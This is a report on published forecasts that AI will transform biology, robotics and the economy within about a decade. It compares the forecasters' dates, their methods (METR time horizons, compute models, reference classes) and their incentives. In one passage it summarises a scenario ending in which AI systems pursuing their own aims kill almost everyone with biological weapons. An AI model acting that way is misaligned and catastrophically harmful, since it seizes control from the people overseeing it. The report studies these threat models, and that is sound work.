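# Forecasts that biology, robotics and the economy will be transformed together within a decade

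## The three changes and what it means for them to come together

Some forecasters expect human biology, robots and the structure of the economy all to change radically within about ten years. They usually expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause all three changes by doing the research, controlling the robots and taking over much of the work. This is a joint forecast, meaning that it predicts several events within the same period, and it is wrong if any one of them does not happen in time.

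Suppose the AI these forecasts depend on arrives in 2028. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, modelled how an economy would change once machines could do human work. In the model, electricity generation doubles by about 2032 and again by 2034. Factories go from making almost no autonomous robots to making tens of millions, and self-driving excavators and cranes build more factories. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after such AI appeared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates that sort of pace by compressing the century from 1925 into ten years. On that timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb some 200 days later. Astronauts walk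 on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

### Thresholds that someone could check

"Radical change" is too loose a phrase to hold a forecaster to, so each field needs a modest threshold and a radical one.

The change in biology is enhancement, which means raising health, lifespan or abilities above today's normal range. Curing a cancer does not count by itself, because it returns a patient to that range. A treatment that slows ageing would meet the modest threshold. A trial could show that a treatment slows ageing by giving it to people who do not yet have the diseases of old age and finding that several of those diseases come later than in a comparison group.

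The radical threshold is a large rise in lifespan, say 20 years. Amodei's figure is much higher, a doubling to 150, but he concedes in a footnote that nobody may be able to tell within the decade whether it has happened. A woman aged 80 in 2028 will be 90 at most in 2038, however well the drugs work. Life expectancy would give partial evidence sooner. Demographers calculate it from the death rates at each age in a single year, so it would jump as soon as those rates fell. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add about eight years to life expectancy. Adding 20 years would mean cutting them by more than four-fifths. Statisticians would notice a fall that large within a year or two, but they still could not say whether the gain would hold at ages that nobody has yet reached.

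The change in robotics would be general-purpose robots, which can do many kinds of physical work in places not specially set up for them. Most industrial robots today don't qualify, because they follow scripts or a human operator's commands. The modest threshold is a robot that is useful in many workplaces, such as warehouses, hospitals and building sites, without engineers retraining it for each one. The radical threshold is robots that can replace most manual labour, which requires enough robots as well as capable ones. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision gearboxes currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, which is therefore something like 17,000 a year. Robot production of all kinds doubles about every three years on average, and would grow tenfold in ten years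 at that pace. Humanoid production may well grow faster than average, but there are at least hundreds of millions of manual workers, and continuing the present trend would not come close to replacing most of them by 2036.

Economic restructuring means a large, lasting change in growth, in who or what does the work, and in who receives the income. Growth is the easiest to check because governments publish figures for it. The modest threshold is growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, about twice the usual rate in rich countries, at which output doubles every 14 to 18 years. The radical threshold is output doubling every one to two years, or growth of 41 to 100 per cent a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 4.5 per cent a year is about one and a half times its original size, while one that doubles every two years is 32 times its original size.

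In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei suggests that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. That range lies between the two thresholds and means a doubling every four to seven years. Amodei is referring to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, whereas Binder's yearly doubling is of physical output, such as steel, machines and kilowatt-hours. Binder declines to convert this output into GDP, arguing that prices would collapse once machines made everything. Ranking the two forecasts would therefore require a conversion that Binder thinks would mislead. An economy could also be restructured without crossing either threshold, for example if machines took over most office work while GDP grew at 3 per cent.

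### Coincidence, common cause and coupling

The three changes could all arrive by 2036 purely by coincidence. For example, a long-running trial of an ageing drug could succeed, cheap car components could bring down the price of robots, and cheaper energy could speed up economic growth. In that case, a forecaster couldn't use progress in one field to predict progress in the other two.

Most of the forecasters think the three changes share a cause, advanced AI, that would make all of them more likely at once. The Forethought paper gives the reasoning. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, research as a whole accelerates, and a century of technological progress fits into less than a decade. The three changes could still arrive years apart. Forethought expects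 the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

Coupling means that progress in one field directly speeds up progress in another. This is a stronger claim than that the three changes will happen in the same decade. Laboratory robots might run more experiments, which would help biologists learn faster. Economic growth might fund more laboratories and robot factories.

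Some of the three changes are more closely linked than others. Robotics and the economy are nearly inseparable in Binder's argument, because production today is limited by the inability to manufacture workers, and robots that build robots would remove that limit. Biology is much less closely tied to the other two. Binder writes that whether AI can substitute for doctors is irrelevant to how fast the automated economy grows. In Amodei's account, an AI biologist could control laboratory robots but could equally well tell human staff which experiments to run, so a stall in robotics would only slow the progress he forecasts, whereas it would invalidate Binder's forecast.

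The three changes can also slow one another. Binder expects that in the early years investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods will become more expensive before they become cheap. Hospitals and laboratories would presumably be among those outbid.

Their shared dependence on AI progress makes all three changes more likely to happen together than if they were unrelated. It also means that if AI progress stalls, the main reason to expect any of them disappears.

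### Powerful AI, and AI in late 2026

Amodei calls the common cause powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it would work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control existing robots and laboratory equipment. It would run in millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed and able to cooperate with the others. Binder uses a different threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. AGI in this sense need not be smarter than a Nobel laureate, but it must be affordable, which Amodei's definition does not require.

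AI systems in late 2026 meet parts of both definitions. They have proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a full day. Their hacking skills led the US government to place temporary export controls on one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. They are also erratic. Binder, a researcher, tried and failed to automate their own job, and compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

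Binder concluded in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. Two months earlier, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". They disagreed about how far off such AI was, but neither thought it already existed.

### Two clocks

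Some forecasts count from the date they are made, so a ten-year forecast made in December 2026 expires in December 2036. Others count from the arrival of the AI. Amodei's five to ten years and Binder's yearly doubling both start at that point, so both are conditional forecasts of what would happen if the AI arrived.

The table adds Amodei's five to ten years to several starting dates. One comes from a Forecasting Research Institute poll, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the median one gave this an 80 per cent chance and named 2047 as the likeliest date if it happens. The starting events differ between rows, so the table shows only how much the end date can shift.

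| Source of the starting date | AI arrives | Five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei in 2024, earliest case | 2026 | 2031–2036 |
| Amodei in June 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2032–2038 |
| Binder, early case | 2030 | 2035–2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | 2047 | 2052–2057 |
| Binder, late case | 2050 | 2055–2060 |

Only the top row falls wholly inside the calendar decade, and 2026 is nearly over. A headline writer could still describe every row as "transformation within ten years".

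Even a careful reader can mistakenly count the years from the essay's publication instead of from the AI's arrival. In the 2024 essay, Amodei invites readers to imagine the medical advances all achieved "7-12 years from now", which allows two years for the AI to arrive and five to ten more for the advances. Counting the five to ten years from 2024 would date the changes to 2029–2034, which is too early even on what Amodei called an aggressive timeline.

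Forecasts of the starting date keep changing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures group, who moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. One of its milestones is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a narrower achievement than powerful AI, so a decade counted from that milestone would start too soon.

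Whether the decade ends in 2036 or starts when powerful AI arrives also changes how much a delay matters. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. This seems fair if the decade starts when powerful AI arrives, but not if it ends in 2036. If AGI came in 2030, three years of slow adoption would use up about half the time left before the end of 2036. Anyone can check a forecast for 2036 once the year is over, but no one can refute a forecast about the decade after powerful AI until that AI arrives.

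### Capability, product and widespread use

A demonstration shows a capability, meaning that a machine or a drug has done something under favourable conditions, but it can be mistaken for a change in the world. A product that a customer can buy or a doctor can prescribe comes later. Diffusion, the spread of a working technology into ordinary use, comes later still.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) divides a robot's progress from capability to product into five steps: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validation in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment. Assembling IKEA furniture is still at the first step. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a person drove the screws. Sorting packages on a conveyor belt has reached validation in the laboratory. A humanoid from the company Figure did it for an hour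 with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, about four times slower than an average worker. Picking varied items in a warehouse has reached production. Boston Dynamics sells a robot called Stretch that unloads heavy boxes from containers, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems work more than 99 per cent of the time. Even production deployment is far from widespread use, since a robot can be profitable in a few warehouses while people still do nearly all the lifting worldwide.

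The stages do not always come in order, either. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500. But *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that robots still fail about 88 per cent of household tasks, so counting sales would overstate what the machines can do in a home.

The three thresholds fall at different stages of a technology's development and adoption. A treatment that slows ageing could cross its modest threshold with one successful trial, before it goes on sale. Robots cross theirs only once many workplaces use them. A technology barely affects growth figures until it is in wide use, so the economic change should be the last to show up in the data, even if AI causes all three at once.

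Biology also has a long middle stage, regulatory approval. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators. At that pace, a drug against ageing that entered the process in 2029 would reach patients in 2036 or 2037, at the edge of the calendar decade. Amodei thinks that drugs with large effects could get through in about a year, and points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which took nine months. Approved treatments then have to spread, and even Amodei is cautious about how fast that will happen. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

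## Published forecasts and the order of events they describe

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is probably the best-known forecast of what would follow powerful AI, but it does not analyse robotics. Amodei mentions the field once, in a parenthesis alongside manufacturing and energy, and then discusses five other subjects: physical health, mental health, poverty, governance, and the meaning of work. The only robots in the argument are laboratory equipment. Anyone who cites the essay as a forecast that biology, robotics and the economy will all change together is adding the claim about robotics.

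### Amodei's three essays

Amodei is most specific about biology. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarises his medical predictions as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei expects most mental illness to be cured or prevented on the same schedule, five to ten years after powerful AI. Beyond treating disease, he predicts that people will control traits such as their weight and appearance, and might live twice as long.

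He is very sceptical that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He also thinks copying a human mind into software will probably take longer than the decade. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is ten times the top of his "50 to 100 years" range, so that range is best read as a rough guess at the scale of the change.

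He is less sure about the economy. He is "hopeful, though not confident" that poor countries could overtake rich countries' current living standards. By his figures, GDP per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He gives no date for closing that gap. To reach $75,000 in ten years, GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow by about 44 per cent a year.

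Amodei's two 2026 essays shift the focus to jobs and growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he saw a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses whatever companies and governments do. He also added a condition to his medical forecast, warning that without reform the large number of new drug candidates would "jam or overload" regulators.

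He had given 2026 as the earliest date powerful AI might arrive, but his estimate has since moved slightly later. In January 2026 he thought it might be one to two years away, though it could also be "considerably further out".

### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, counts time from a different point, when AI can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour". They think an explosive expansion of industry would probably follow, along with the compressed century.

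They touch on all three fields but give few details. They write that medical advances could "drastically extend" healthy lifespans and that everyone might live as today's billionaires do, but they do not say which treatments would come, how many robots there would be or how fast GDP would grow. Their main subject is the dangers of such a decade, including new weapons and seizures of power, which they can discuss by assuming only that technology would speed up.

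In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. They thought the compressed century "likely" if AI could replace researchers. The chance of the whole forecast is the product of these two probabilities, but they gave no number for either.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for developments in all three fields. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task.

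In this forecast, large changes in the physical world do not begin until 2028. People who have lost their jobs build factories in special economic zones, following instructions from an AI through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. New medicines arrive weekly, and by late 2029 most diseases have cures.

The scenario splits into two endings in late 2027. In one, AI systems pursuing their own aims kill almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, a small group of people keeps control of the AI, and robots become commonplace in 2029. In both endings, robots multiply and GDP soars, so in this account the economic change does not depend on whether the AI is safe.

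A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 24 times the number of humanoids that Epoch AI thinks could be made with the current gearbox supply. The scenario's robots need not all be humanoids, but its factories would still have to overcome similar shortages within about a year. The scenario is vaguer about biology. It mostly describes cures, and neither ending describes healthy people living much longer.

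The dates were early even by the estimates of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median forecast, the date he considers equally likely to prove too early or too late, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median had moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026.

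The forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder, the narrower milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had found that coding systems were improving faster than they expected.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group said its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

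A month earlier, *AI 2040*, by the same group, the AI Futures Project, had urged governments to do exactly that. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040, and calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". Even with strict limits on AI and robot production, the average person's real wealth in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year. So the group thinks AI could restructure the economy well before it becomes superintelligent.

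### Altman, Hassabis and Kurzweil

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI agents doing real mental work had arrived that year, that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The 2026 forecast has come true, at least in mathematics. Altman also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grew rich quickly. He said little about human enhancement except that direct links between brains and computers might come by 2035.

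Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. He also thought that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade, and that a breakthrough in useful robots, perhaps humanoids, could come within a couple of years. In a later interview with the *Guardian*, he guessed that the whole change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster.

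His medical timetable is tighter than Amodei's. If AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035 and cures for every disease arrive by about 2035, the AI has at most five years to find and test them. The dates are easier to reconcile if specialised systems do much of this research before AGI arrives. DeepMind already has one such system, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, which he has forecast for decades. He expects the most diligent patients to reach "longevity escape velocity" around the early 2030s, when each year of medical research would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. Only the first two dates fall within the decade starting in 2026.

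### What each forecast covers

The table includes Binder's August 2026 model, which leaves out biology altogether.

| Forecast | Starting condition | Biology | Robots | Economy | Time allowed | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI, 2026 at the earliest | 50–100 years of progress; lifespan perhaps doubled | Named only | Poor countries may pass today's rich ones | 5–10 years from the start | "Could very easily be wrong" |
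| Amodei, January and June 2026 | Powerful AI, perhaps 2027–2028 | Many more drugs, if regulators keep up | No forecast of civilian robots | Growth of 10–20% a year; half of entry-level office jobs disrupted | 1–5 years for the jobs | AI "likely" if scaling laws hold |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, March 2025 | AI that can replace researchers | Much longer healthy lives possible | Explosive industrial growth | Great abundance possible | Under 10 years from the start | "Likely" once the AI exists |
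| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI automates its own research in 2027 | Most diseases cured by late 2029 | A million a month by end of 2028 | "Stratospheric" growth in 2028 | By 2030 | Median pace for 2027; up to 5 times faster or slower |
| Altman, June 2025 | None; uses calendar dates | Brain–computer links, perhaps by 2035 | Real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Job losses and rapid enrichment | Mostly by 2035 | "Likely" for 2026, "may" for 2027 |
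| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in 5–10 years | All disease cured, perhaps | Breakthrough in a couple of years | Ten times the Industrial Revolution | About 10 years for medicine | "Maybe" |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s | Mainly microscopic medical robots | Cheaper goods | To 2045 | Firm dates |
| Binder, August 2026 | AGI, between 2030 and 2050 | Not covered | Tens of millions | Physical output doubling yearly | Several years from the start | Timing of AGI very uncertain |

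MacAskill and Moorhouse, Kokotajlo and colleagues, Altman and Hassabis all say something about biology, robotics and the economy. Only Kokotajlo and colleagues date events in all three fields, and even they treat biology mainly as the curing of disease. Amodei and Kurzweil say the most about enhancement but the least about robots that could replace manual workers. No one in the table gives a probability that all three changes will happen within the same ten years.

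### Mental work first, factories later

In most of these forecasts, AI takes over mental work first, starting with programming and then research. The effects reach factories and robots later, because a company can copy software in seconds but has to build a factory. Altman's timetable follows this order from 2025 to 2027, and *AI 2027* places the robots a year or so later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect industrial expansion to follow faster research, and in Binder's forecast, robots multiply only after AGI exists.

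The forecasts differ on when biology is transformed relative to the other changes. Amodei expects advances in biology to follow directly from faster research, without waiting for better robots. In *AI 2027*, the new drugs arrive at about the same time as the new factories, and approval is still "excruciatingly" slow by the AI's standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to lag. Kurzweil expects patients' remaining life expectancy to start rising only a few years after human-level AI, and more than a decade before the Singularity.

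The economic change comes in at least two stages. The office job losses Amodei predicts could come before the robots, or without them. The timing of rapid growth is less clear. In *AI 2027*, GDP is already "ballooning" at the end of 2027, a year before the factories reach a million robots a month, so the first burst of growth must come largely from software and mental work. In Binder's model, rapid growth comes from physical production and can't start until the machines are built. If Binder is right, AI could replace many office workers while growth stayed fairly ordinary for several years.

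As of late 2026, AI's success in mathematics and programming fits the first stage of nearly every forecast in the table, but it is much weaker evidence for the later stages, which depend on factories and clinical trials. The shortage of capable robots doesn't yet count against *AI 2027*, which predicts a robot boom in 2028, but Altman's timetable can be tested sooner.

### Who makes the forecasts

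Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all lead companies that sell AI, and investors pay more for a company whose product might soon do most of the world's work. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Warnings can also benefit a company, and Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a pitch for Anthropic as the one laboratory "worrying out loud". But all three see unreleased models and internal results before outsiders do, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

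The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has less to gain financially. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit research foundation. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and, according to 80,000 Hours, risked losing millions of dollars in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The group's reputation is at stake, however, because it is best known for one scenario with a year in its title. During 2025, it moved its forecast dates later, which is some evidence that this concern did not stop it from changing its mind.

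The forecasts from the nonprofit behind *AI 2027* are not fully independent of the AI companies. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. In August 2026 Kokotajlo drew partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. He suspected that they were overestimating and used 2 times instead, but he still based much of his view of the trend on the surveys. When a company head and a nonprofit give similar dates, they may partly be drawing on the same evidence.

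### How much weight a scenario can bear

In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the group wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The scenario is a hypothesis told as a story, so its figure of a million robots a month is an assumption about what a superhuman AI could organise, not evidence that it could.

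Detail makes a scenario easier to check. The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions and found that the early 2026 chapter of its scenario, "Coding Automation", held up well. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI research into one national effort, which the group concluded had probably not happened. AI companies' security was also weaker than predicted, and the largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

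This is a respectable record, but it covers only the first part of the scenario. The group wrote that its forecast was "substantially more grounded" up to the end of 2026, because until then it could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. The robot factories and the cures come later. The scenario could be right about programming and still be wrong about robot hardware or clinical trials, and the group's grades so far give almost no information about robot hardware or clinical trials.

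## How forecasters estimate dates and joint probabilities

Most published dates are for AI itself, because a forecaster who expects AI to cause all three changes must first estimate when the AI will arrive. Forecasters do this by extending a trend, modelling the inputs to AI research, looking at how often similar things have happened before, or using structured judgment. Each method depends on an assumption that can shift the estimated date by years. Far fewer people have worked on the separate problem of estimating the probability that all three changes happen together.

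### Extending a trend

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system takes.

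Time horizons have grown exponentially. In January, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, after enlarging its set of tasks.

A forecaster turns this trend into a date by taking the present horizon, deciding what horizon the AI would need, and counting the doublings in between. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, tested in spring 2026, had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. If the AI needed a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, that figure would have to double a little over nine times. At 131 days per doubling, this would take until August 2029.

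The table varies two of the assumptions in this rough calculation. The first doubling takes 131 days in every row.

| Each later doubling takes | AI does a working month (160 hours) | AI does a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | November 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| The same time | Spring 2028 | August 2029 |
| 10% more time than the one before | November 2028 | Mid-2031 |

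The choice between a month and a year seems arbitrary, but it moves the date in the middle row by about 16 months. The shape of the trend matters more. In the top row, the doublings speed up enough that the horizon becomes infinite by late 2029, which never happens in the bottom row. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing a single setting for this shape can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

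The curve could steepen or flatten. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI is coming. But shortages of chips, investment or energy could flatten it. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. That is good evidence about the past, but a curve can stay close to exponential for years before it bends.

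Measurement errors in METR's data have a limited effect on forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

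Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI, and this problem is harder to fix. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may therefore seem to grow faster because AI systems have reached an easier part of the scale.

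METR's tasks are also self-contained and a computer can mark them, which is not true of most jobs. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore tested models on much longer and more open-ended work. The exponential trend continued on the checkable tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. So a date from this trend estimates when AI could do long programming jobs with clear answers, but powerful AI also needs judgement.

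### Modelling the inputs

Forecasters use input models to try to estimate what would happen if chip production slowed or AI began to speed up its own development. A trend line can't show this because it leaves out the causes of the trend. Forecasters using input models start by estimating how much effective compute the AI they are forecasting would need. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.

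Early versions of this method used the human brain as the target. The AI Futures Project recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain and gave a date of 2050. These forecasts were very sensitive to the size of the target.

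Newer models add a feedback loop, in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. Thomas Kwa of METR built a small one with eight settings, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its central equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles what they get done, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power raise S′, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows, so better algorithms automate more research, which in turn speeds up improvement in the algorithms.

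Kwa ran the model many times with different plausible settings. In the median run, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. The date is latest when β is high or when improvements in AI are slow to automate more tasks, but it falls after 2036 only if both settings are unfavourable. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. But Kwa calls the settings "basically educated guesses", and the model can't be tested on the years before 2025 because AI automated so little research then.

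The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update includes an even simpler calculation. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

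Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would delay the forecast date by only about four months. The date is more sensitive to uncertainty about the present uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift is 1.04, an excess of only 0.04 over 1, which would delay the date by nearly two years, to 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that two other ways of setting the target, by time horizon and by AI companies' revenue, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but weaker evidence than if different people had done the three calculations. Kokotajlo chose the settings for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

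Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed the forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to a METR study which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

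The forecasters kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new figure. In the median remaining run, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers arrives in February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them now think such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave such an AI even odds of arriving before 2029.

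The public evidence for a shift this large is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, which would remove much of the reason for the new dates. Filtering is also a concern, because if fewer than one run in 25 survives, the model itself may be wrong, and discarding runs does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

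Changing a model can shift a forecast as much as new evidence can. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the new version treated AI's contribution to research differently. New evidence over the same period had a smaller effect.

### Reference classes and structured judgement

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The starting estimate is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set, so it depends on which cases the forecaster includes.

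The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how an estimate can depend on the choice of historical comparison. Dan Mayland estimated the chance that AI would help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since the prize began, which would suggest about an 18 per cent chance of another in any five years. But Mayland noted that the problems had existed for roughly a century on average, counting the years before the prize. A rate of one solution per century gives about a 5 per cent chance over five years. Forecasters face a similar choice with robots, whose production they could compare with that of cars or smartphones.

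Mayland relied on neither base rate. He gave 40 per cent by 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Hassabis had said DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI then published a solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Both base rates came from a world in which only people did mathematics, so neither was much of a guide to what AI would do. Reference classes for AI-driven change generally have this problem, because the forecast is that the future will stop resembling the past.

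Mayland's 2 per cent for 2027 may still turn out to be a good forecast. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which under its rules can't happen until at least two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Mayland had found the rule in the fine print, which he reads first for every question.

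His other steps added structured judgement to a base rate. To forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in self-driving cars, he checked how the question defined its terms, then started from the late 2024 share of 0.27 per cent. Other technologies had spread slowly at first, then fast, then levelled off, and he judged that self-driving cars were near the start of the fast part. He assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030.

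The last step was a pre-mortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. For instance, an accident might cause a regulatory backlash. The most important assumption is the annual doubling, and a single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to under 9 per cent.

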